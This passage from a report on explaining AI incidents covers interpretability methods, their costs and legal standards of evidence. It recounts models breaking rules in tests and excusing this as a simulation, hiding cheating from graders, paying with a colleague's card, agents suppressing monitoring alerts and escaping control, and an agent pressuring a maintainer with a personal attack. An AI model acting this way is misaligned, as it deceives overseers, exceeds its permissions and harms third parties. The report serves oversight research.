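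Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, rather than about the data. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm at one point and denied it 200 actions later, so it may not have held a single belief that better tools could find.

### The search for a cause in training

Mythos 5's behaviour was also a surprise. In the model's system card, Anthropic had rated its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in a simulation of the incidents that the company built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. So the researchers searched Mythos 5's training for an explanation.

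They used AI classifiers to look for biased reasoning in the tasks the models had trained on. The classifiers flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in this training and 2.0% late in it. Most cases were mild, and in the most common type, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation. The pattern from the incident, in which the model excused a reckless or dishonest act because the environment was simulated, appeared in about 0.025% of episodes. These episodes were concentrated in flawed computer-use tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

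In that case the model was right about the sandbox. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which would be unexpected if training had been rewarding it. The company found no single root cause.

The investigation found a probable contributing cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on a few tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, with reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released that one, which it now considers a mistake. When researchers resumed training from a checkpoint from the middle of training with a wider range of such tasks, the average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about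 4.1 for the released model.

Retraining gives better evidence of a cause than searching through old episodes, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. It still explains only a general tendency, not why the model uploaded that package on that occasion. The activations do not seem to have contributed to the search. For the Russian replies, the NLA descriptions mentioned a language, which gave the researchers something specific to look for in the training data. But a description such as "building a justification" could fit almost any flawed task.

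### Earlier episodes with Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already examined activations during misbehaviour by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described the results in the model's system card. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that material, reports that an early version of the model accidentally saw the answers to a task after an overly broad database query. The model submitted the leaked value but widened its confidence interval so that the answer would not look implausibly precise. According to the summary, features for rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and a written description of the activations referred to cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability".

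The widened interval already suggests concealment, so here the activations mostly support what an investigator would have suspected. They would be more convincing with a control in which the model chooses a plausible interval for an honest estimate, because a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might be active there too if it responds to any concern about how an answer will look.

IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad. If this interpretation is correct, the activations revealed a motive that someone reading only the scratchpad would have missed. This is closer to what an investigator would want from internals than the Mythos 5 case, where the activations mostly added weak support to a suspicion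 the researchers already had.

Both episodes concern a model that Anthropic was still developing. IST, a security think tank, notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved but did not claim that reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared.

### The UK incident and independent reviews

The UK AI Security Institute investigated the incident there by editing summaries and questioning the model, and Anthropic, the model's developer, assessed it separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain these actions.

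XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had departed somewhat less from its task, since it tried permitted methods first. Some of the exercises were faulty because their instructions forbade using the network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route. An investigator can find a contributing cause like this by reading the instructions, but the faulty instructions don't explain why the model responded to an impossible task by breaking the rules.

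Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped newer models behave better, but the institute could not rule out that they did so only because they recognised a test. Activations might help to settle this, because researchers using NLAs have found signs of test awareness that models did not write down. Researchers would first need to check that the readings don't just reflect the artificial style of the prompts, and show that suppressing what the NLAs detect makes the newer models attack more often.

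METR is to review both sets of incidents independently. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week review of the first set, with an option to extend it. METR gets wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. For the UK case, Järviniemi and colleagues report that the institute is sharing its transcripts and relevant access.

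Reviewers with transcripts and a working model can repeat the resampling experiments. To check the internal evidence, they would also need the activations and the NLA, or would need to have Anthropic run the missing controls for them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can dispute its reading of the chain of thought, but nobody outside the company can recompute the 19% or 11.6% figures without the weights.

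METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown also relied on text. The Google DeepMind team specialises in model internals, so its choice suggests that a behavioural test that takes little effort can be the better first step even for people who can examine activations.

### Tests and ordinary use

The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute happened during tests, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic considers the same misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Testing also made the incidents easier to investigate, because the company had complete transcripts, knew which model had produced them, and could rerun it without asking a customer for permission.

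On its alignment blog, Anthropic mentions an incident that happened outside testing, involving an autonomous agent named MJ Rathbun that ran on OpenClaw software. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's proposed code change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. To explain the attack from the model's internals, an investigator would have to find whoever ran the agent, recover its instructions and history, and identify the exact model. If the weights were not public, the investigator would also need the developer's help. Most of this work would come before anyone looked at an activation, and it might turn up an instruction that explained the attack.

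The methotrexate reply would be harder to investigate than the PyPI incident in these practical respects, but the question about the model's internals is simpler. "Did the model represent a weekly schedule?" is more precise than "Did it really believe it was in a simulation?", and pharmacists know which drugs patients take weekly. An investigator could therefore run the same tool on hundreds of prompts with known answers and measure how often the tool is wrong. Anthropic could not easily do this for belief or rationalisation.

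## What it costs, who can do it and when it is worth doing

A developer first has to train transcoders, a sparse autoencoder or an NLA for the model under investigation, and has to do this once per model version. Testing the resulting tool on hundreds of prompts with known answers then takes few resources. Every incident, however, takes new computing time and, above all, analysts' time.

### The fixed cost

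Most published figures are for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports an actual run on a small Llama model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one for an NLA. The last column is based on a rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

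| Tool | Model | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Llama-3.2-1B | 136 (17 hours on 8 chips) | $400 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma 2 2B | about 210 (estimate) | $630 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma 2 9B | about 3,844 (estimate) | $11,500 |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | 576 (1.5 days on 16 chips) | $1,700 |

The NLA is cheap for the size of its model because it reads a single layer, while the transcoders cover every layer. None of these figures includes salaries or failed runs. The work can also need a lot of storage. The activations for the Llama run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but Draye and colleagues compressed them to about four.

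Nobody has published a figure for a large commercial model, but a rough estimate is possible. A cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many parameters for writing to later layers as for reading, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $F$ features, $d$ numbers per activation and $T$ training tokens, and the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training takes about

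$$6\,F\,d\left(1 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right)T$$

operations. This comes within 3% of both Gemma estimates. For a model shaped like Llama-3.1-70B, with an assumed 10 million features and 5 billion tokens, it gives about 56,000 H100-hours, or $170,000. With 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, the scale of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cost would be about $1.6 million. The true cost could be much lower, because most features are inactive on any given token and software can skip them. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that this could in principle save a factor of up to $L/2$, and Draye and colleagues have built part of it into their library.

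A developer can afford such sums but has to pay again when the model changes enough. An NLA may carry over to a fine-tuned version, which would save training a new one. In a small experiment on a 28-layer model, *Exploring generalization in NLA's* found that a few verbalisers placed across the network could cover most layers. Neuron-based systems such as ADAG avoid the cost of training transcoders. An outsider has no fixed cost if somebody has already released the tools for the right model. Otherwise, the cost is prohibitive for a large model.

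### A budget for one short answer

Computing an attribution graph takes one backward pass through the model for each feature explained, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot runs on an open model with 8 billion parameters, for which transcoders already exist. If its assembled input has 2,000 tokens with 200 active features on each, the full graph would contain 400,000 features and take about seven GPU-hours, or $21. Memory is a worse problem, because a table of every feature's effect on every other would have 160 billion entries. An adaptive method starts from the output and explores only the most influential nodes. Limited to 5,000 nodes, it would finish in about five minutes.

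The hardware is not a serious obstacle either. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, recommend 15 GB of graphics memory for a model with 2 billion parameters and up to 40 GB for larger ones. Google's Colab service offers 15 GB free. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Reading the graph takes much longer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites a report that an experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt. The budget below allows for five graphs: one for the incident, one for a version of the prompt that produces "weekly", and three for control questions about daily drugs. It assumes an analyst costs $100 an hour.

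| Work | Quantity | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | 6 analyst-hours, 1 GPU-hour | Assumed | $603 |
| Computing five graphs | Half a GPU-hour | Calculated from the assumptions above | $2 |
| Reading them | 10 analyst-hours | Published figure of two hours each | $1,000 |
| Interventions and controls | 8 analyst-hours | Assumed | $800 |
| Blind repeat by a second analyst | 10 analyst-hours | Same published figure | $1,000 |

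The internal work costs about $2,800, nearly five times as much as the behavioural tests, and almost all of that is labour. This is probably an underestimate, because the two-hour figure comes from research prompts that are usually much shorter than a chatbot's full input. The sum is still small for investigating an error that put somebody in hospital, but that doesn't settle whether the work would produce anything useful.

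### A budget for an agent

An agent might perform 1,000 actions and write 500 tokens for each, with an average of 100,000 tokens of history in its input. At 200 active features per token, the average input for one action would have 20 million active features, too many for a full attribution graph. An NLA could describe any of the activations, but each description is about 500 tokens long. One description for each of the 500,000 tokens the agent wrote would add up to nearly 190 million words, which would take a person more than six years of full-time work to read.

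Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that covering a transcript completely is practical up to around 10,000 tokens, which is only 20 of these 1,000 actions. So the investigator has to choose where to look, and resampling is a good way to choose. This budget assumes that the developer already has an NLA, and that the model costs $10 per million tokens it writes and $0.50 per million tokens of history it rereads.

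| Work | Quantity | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | 25 analyst-hours | Assumed, 1.5 minutes per action | $2,500 |
| Resampling from 20 points | 2,000 runs of ten actions, 20 analyst-hours | Assumed | $3,100 |
| NLA descriptions at the same points | 10,000 descriptions, half of them of control passages | Published length, assumed number | $50 |
| Checking a tenth of them by hand | 25 analyst-hours | Assumed, 1.5 minutes each | $2,500 |
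| Interventions | 15 analyst-hours | Assumed | $1,500 |

The total is about $9,700, including $4,050 for the internal work. The descriptions cost almost nothing compared with the time needed to check whether they are right.

Finding an incident can cost more than explaining it. After its first search missed some transcripts, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Even at an assumed one cent per review, those reviews would cost $92,000.

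### What automation saves

Labour dominates both budgets, so automation could lower them a good deal. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues still described labelling and grouping features as "highly manual". Birardi and Paulo have since automated both steps with fixed rules. Their software runs a few related prompts, records where each feature responds, and groups the features that behave alike. For example, it puts features that always peak on "Texas" in a Texas group, and features that peak just before "Austin" in a group that promotes that word.

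The researchers tested the groups on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had 1,182 features. The software sorted 458 of them into eight groups, whereas a human annotator had put 21 into five. The researchers then tried to make questions about the 49 other states produce "Austin" by suppressing each state's own groups and amplifying those from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. The comparison only partly tests the human groups, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs and the software supplied the groups for those graphs in both conditions.

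The rules worked less well on tasks further from the one for which the researchers had developed them. When the researchers swapped every pair of states, the answer changed as intended in 72.8% of cases. The figure was 77.8% for questions about book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. With random features, it was at most 7.6% in any of these subjects. The software also tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair and kept the best. In all four subjects, the researchers already knew the intermediate step, which an investigator is usually trying to discover.

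Plausible labels are very easy to generate, so an automated graph can contain hundreds that nobody has checked. Automatic scores for labels are only a limited check. Birardi and Paulo cite research in which sparse-autoencoder features from a model with random weights, which had learned nothing, could score about as well as features from a trained one. ADAG also needs some human judgement, because Arora and colleagues choose the number of clusters by hand. Anthropic used AI graders throughout its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident and acknowledges that it could not manually verify all of their output.

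Spot-checking the labels is a reasonable compromise. If an analyst checks 59 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%, by the same arithmetic as for 59 re-runs. At three minutes per label, this takes about three hours. If both analysts did this instead of reading all five graphs, the internal work on the methotrexate reply would fall from $2,800 to about $1,400. They should still check every label the conclusion depends on, because even with an error rate below 5%, the "weekly dosing" label could be wrong.

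### When the investigated party holds the evidence

Only the developer can examine the internals of a closed model, however much an outsider can spend, so the company under investigation produces the evidence about itself. Even without falsifying anything, it can influence the findings by choosing which layer, tokens and controls to use and which of several inconclusive results to publish. Nobody else can repeat the analysis with different choices.

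A company can still be candid when it investigates itself. Anthropic's September assessment was harsher on its own model than its July account had been. But Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident only when they were assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. It was in a set of transcripts they had missed in their first search, and it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into third parties' systems.

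If the model's weights are public, the problem largely disappears. The patient's expert can draw a graph with circuit-tracer, or use the Neuronpedia website without writing code, and the pharmacy chain's expert can check it. This is an advantage for a company choosing a model for a medical chatbot, although the open models with ready-made tools are mostly small.

For closed models, the usual arrangement so far is a contract. Anthropic's published terms for METR's review do not mention activations or NLAs. Anthropic can veto an extension, though it says it intends to allow METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. A voluntary contract also depends on the company wanting a review. Courts can compel disclosure in some cases, but a regulator or a patient who has not sued may have no way to compel it.

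Outsiders could also work on the developer's premises, as METR's team did when it read transcripts at OpenAI. To examine the model's internals, the visitors would choose the prompts, controls and settings, and the developer's staff would run the tests on a preserved copy of the model.

Developers have two serious objections to sharing a model's internals. The first is that internals contain trade secrets. A list of a model's features might reveal what a company trained it on, and large numbers of raw activations might help a competitor imitate it. The second is that the weights could be stolen. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, which would fit on a thumb drive, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

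Both are good reasons not to hand over the weights, but an outside investigator only needs to take away graphs, scores and written descriptions, which are small. If the developer inspected everything the investigator took out and capped it at 100 MB per visit, carrying out that model's weights would take 1,400 visits. The trade-secret objection is harder to meet, because a graph detailed enough to check may also reveal something about training. A confidentiality agreement can cover that, but then the public cannot fully evaluate the report.

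Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to the National Deep Inference Facility, whose servers would let researchers trace open models remotely. A developer could offer approved investigators a similar service for a closed model. The investigators would still have to trust that the developer was running the version involved in the incident, unless it had saved fingerprints of the activations at the time.

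### When to look inside

An investigator should examine the model's internals when behavioural tests leave more than one possible explanation, those explanations imply different internal processes, and the answer would change what somebody does next. If a log, a configuration error or a prompt edit is enough to explain the output, examining the internals adds cost and another chance of error.

By this rule, nobody needed features to explain the corrupted tokens from Anthropic's servers or the effect of Grok's changed system prompt. Opus 4.7's attack on a real company didn't require an internal examination either, since a note forbidding access stopped it completely. An internal examination was justified for Mythos 5, because re-runs could not show whether it had doubts that it didn't write down. The tools were too weak to settle this, so the result should be discounted, but the attempt was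 still reasonable.

The methotrexate reply qualifies only if the easy repairs fail. Suppose the investigator considers it equally likely that the model never represented the weekly schedule and that other influences outweighed it, and that each explanation calls for a different repair. Choosing blindly gives a 50% chance of picking the right one. In the hypothetical test on 100 trained copies, the graphs correctly identified 70% of the models with an outweighed schedule and 80% of those without one. Following the graph would therefore raise the chance to

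$$\frac{0.70 + 0.80}{2} = 75\%$$

The analysis costs $2,800 and removes a 25% risk of starting with the wrong repair. It saves money on average only if that mistake would cost more than $11,200.

Building the graph probably wouldn't be worthwhile for a pharmacy chain. Adding the right leaflet to the prompt and re-running it a thousand times takes an afternoon, so the chain should just try that. When the alternative is retraining a large model or keeping a dangerous one in service for another month, a mistake is far more serious and the graph seems worth building. Training the 100 copies also costs money, and makes sense only if many investigations will use the resulting error rates.

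One exception to the rule is when an investigator has no hypothesis. For the Russian replies, the NLA descriptions were useful because they suggested where to look. Quickly reading the tool's output for ideas is worthwhile if the tool already exists, as long as nobody mistakes those ideas for findings.

### Simple methods or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into tracing computations. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering, and trying more complex ones only when those fail. It also recommends judging a method by whether it solves a task with a checkable answer, such as predicting which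 prompt edit will stop an unwanted behaviour.

The team spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and concluded that these measurements had revealed little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. The team still considers autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for. But it doubts that complete explanations are achievable, partly because the reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing and partly because models compensate when researchers disable a component.

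The pragmatic position's main example uses a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse-autoencoder features, which had taken far more work to develop, did no better. The pragmatic position is therefore compatible with looking inside a model, provided the investigator starts with a probe or a steering vector rather than a graph of 400,000 features.

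Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the goal of full understanding. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information and the results can mislead, whereas a debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He expects understanding a model's internals to help most when its outward behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether it is scheming. Gao also argues that a developer who knows why a fix works can better predict when it will stop working.

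Gao cites his team's work on models trained to have very few connections as evidence of progress. The team can explain some of these models' simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. A researcher can often fully understand one of these smaller circuits in a day. However, the team has to train these models from scratch, so the method can't yet explain a model that is already answering patients. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures.

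A commenter on his post doubts that the goal is attainable even for one specific question, because a complete answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it. Another worries about the pragmatic approach, because developers who use internal readings to improve their models give the models an incentive to obscure whatever the readings detect. Investigators would then get clean readings from models that had learned to hide what they were looking for.

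The pragmatic advice is clearly better for somebody who has to explain an incident this month. The simple methods take less work and settle many cases, and when they fail they at least narrow down which tokens to examine. Gao's argument applies to the remaining cases, where the investigator has to use tools whose error rates on real incidents nobody has measured.

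## What courts, regulators and auditors ask of an explanation

An engineer can work with a tool whose error rate is unknown because a failed repair usually reveals a mistake, but a court may never find out that an explanation it relied on was wrong. However, most legal questions about an incident concern what the company did, and the answers tend to be in logs, test results and emails rather than in the model's activations.

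### Liability

Suppose the methotrexate patient sues the pharmacy chain and the developer for negligence. Roughly, she has to show that they failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Courts usually test causation by asking whether she would still have ended up in hospital if the defendant had acted properly (the but-for test).

Applying the test means imagining a change in the company's conduct, so an investigator can often do it without looking inside the model. If the failure was the lack of a filter, the test is met, because a check for "methotrexate" near "daily" would have stopped the reply. If the failure was supplying the wrong leaflet, the investigator can resample the reply with the right one. If that cuts the rate of "daily" from 8% to 2%, for example, the right leaflet would have prevented this particular error with a probability of 75%.

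Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so a probability of 75% is enough. To meet that standard, the right leaflet would have to at least halve the rate. If it cut the rate only from 8% to 5%, the probability would be 37.5%, and the patient could lose on this point even though the wrong leaflet had clearly raised her risk. Some American courts have applied the same arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, requiring evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

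She might also claim that the chatbot was defective. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An attribution graph might help identify one, but a filter is much easier to explain to a jury. A graph would be more useful for a harm that no simple filter could catch, such as one that develops over months of conversation, although such long inputs are also the hardest to trace.

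Foreseeability and the duty to warn depend on what the company knew or should have known. A graph drawn after the incident shows nothing about what anyone at the company knew beforehand. This holds even if the graph shows an active feature for weekly dosing, which the patient's lawyer would be tempted to present to the jury as proof that the model "knew" the right dose. A reading of the model's internals from before the incident could matter a great deal, for instance if a probe had flagged dosing errors during testing and nobody followed it up. Because such a reading could be used against them, companies may have a reason not to take one.

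### The complaints against OpenAI

The recent lawsuits against OpenAI mostly follow this pattern. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They also alleged that the company had cut short its safety testing of the model. Besides damages, they asked for age checks, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denies responsibility.

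The 377 flags come from a log, and a graph of one reply would add little to them. It might even help the defence by shifting attention from the flags to the model's complexity.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The complaint is more than 80 pages long and has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). According to the state's summary, the main allegations are that the company put speed to market ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*).

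Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI did not adequately disclose the risks it knew about. To prove the design claim, the states would presumably want records of how OpenAI trained the model and what it measured, because these could show what the company was trying to achieve.

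California's suit of 16 November concerns the attack on Hugging Face, so it is the closest to the agent incidents that researchers have examined in detail. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

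The complaint also describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable. This is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a defendant normally needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. OpenAI could have expected that some agent would eventually attack an outside system without being able to predict which agent, which system or which command. A trace of one agent's decision would explain those details, which the law doesn't normally require a defendant to foresee.

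*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure may help show that the danger continues, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

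California wants court orders to end the practices it objects to, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits. None of these remedies depends on why a model wrote a particular token. In the October suits, some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. Evidence from a model's internals could help show this, but it would have to cover the model's general behaviour rather than one output.

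### Rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

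A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked for the reasons, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year so that she could check the result.

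The Court required the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form that lets the person understand the decision and challenge it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

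By this standard, even an accurate attribution graph would be a poor explanation if it had hundreds of nodes. Editing the prompt gives much more suitable information. If a language model had made the decision, the company could report that the model refused her in 80 of 100 runs with her real payment history, but in only 10 of 100 with one late payment removed.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A fluent reason that the model writes when asked would not meet this requirement if the decision depended on something else. Internal evidence might help the company check a simple explanation before sending it out, but the company would still have to show that the evidence was reliable.

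The Court also ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in advance. An outside expert examining a closed model could work under a similar arrangement, with the authority rather than the company deciding what the customer may see.

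The methotrexate patient probably can't use this right, because it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a system makes without human involvement. The chatbot gave her advice but didn't make a decision about her. Her case would be stronger if it had refused to renew her prescription. She can still use Article 15 to request a copy of her personal data, which should include her conversation with the chatbot if the chain has kept it.

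*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. That person has to ask the deployer, which often doesn't have the weights, so the legislators probably didn't expect a trace of the model's features. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the same high-risk categories as the reporting duty in Article 73, which the July regulation postponed to December 2027, so probably few people can use it yet.

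### Incident reports

Regulators usually need to hear about an incident before anyone can explain it. The table shows four duties to report.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death | August 2026, but for few systems before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
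| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 requires a provider to report once a causal link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely, even if the cause has not been proved. If the preserved chatbot recommends daily methotrexate in 8% of re-runs, that link is clear, whichever internal mechanism was responsible. The provider may send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

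Article 55 covers only the most capable models. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes what reports under this article should contain. The reports should include a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguard failures. A developer could include an internal trace, but logs and re-runs can supply most of the information the code mentions. The code allows two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm.

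SB 53 covers a much narrower range of incidents. The methotrexate reply would almost certainly fall outside it, because the law's catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a loss of control, but only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face would be excluded unless another category applied.

One such category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Because the law refers to deceptive techniques, a transcript in which an agent disables its monitor and reports that everything is normal could be enough, without proof of the model's intentions. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description,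 and whether the developer was using the model internally.

These deadlines are too short for most analysis of a model's internals, especially the controls and the blind repeat. Anthropic withdrew its July account of what Mythos 5 believed after about six weeks. A first report should therefore describe what the logs contain and how often the output recurs, and leave the model's motives for a later report.

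Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office request access to a general-purpose model, including source code, to evaluate it. The office is therefore one of the few outside bodies that might eventually compel an internal examination of a closed model, provided it has staff who can carry one out.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the company that deploys a model to prepare most regulatory filings, because it usually has the logs. They also advise investigators to include the possibility that a model worked as designed and still caused harm. This is quite plausible in the methotrexate case, and a report that covered only attacks and malfunctions would omit it.

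### Expert evidence in American courts

If the patient's case reached an American federal court, expert testimony based on an attribution graph would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The judge decides whether it meets these requirements, and a 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that it more likely than not does. Before then, many courts had been treating the requirements as questions for the jury (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

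Courts often judge a method's reliability by five considerations from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The considerations are flexible, so a method can fail one and still be admissible.

**Testing** is the factor the graph meets best, because an expert can check the graph's predictions by intervening on the original model. The expert has to run these tests for this reply, because successful tests on questions about state capitals don't show that the graph for "daily" is right.

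**Peer review and publication.** Anthropic published the original method on its own website rather than in a journal, but in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Outside researchers have since extended it and found faults in it. A judge might well accept that as adequate scrutiny of the method, though nobody outside the case would have reviewed this graph.

**Error rate.** Nobody has measured how often attribution graphs are wrong about real incidents. The available figures come from tests in which researchers planted the cause, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, circuit tracing did no better than using no tool. If the expert's team had run the hypothetical test on 100 trained copies, they could give the jury an error rate for this question, but the other side would ask whether the copies resembled the real chatbot.

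There is no agreed standard for how far to prune a graph, which features to group or how to label them. An opposing lawyer would cite Mahale's result that defensible settings often lead to different conclusions. An expert who had fixed the settings in advance and reported the alternatives would be in a better position, but would still be following their own standard.

**General acceptance.** Interpretability researchers widely accept attribution graphs as a way to find hypotheses, but do not generally accept them as proof of a cause. Ameisen and colleagues, who invented the method, don't present the graphs as proof either, so an expert who told a jury that the graph established why the model wrote "daily" would be claiming more than they do.

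A judge should therefore probably exclude an untested graph as evidence of the cause. An intervention on the preserved model is much easier to defend. The expert could testify that strengthening a feature changed "daily" to "weekly" for most weekly drugs and for no daily ones, and use the graph only to explain why the team chose that feature.

The Raine and California cases are in a California state court, which does not use the *Daubert* test. California judges also exclude speculative expert opinion, but they assess a new scientific technique mainly by whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Good test results would therefore do less to offset the graph's weakest points.

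### When the evidence is itself the work of an AI

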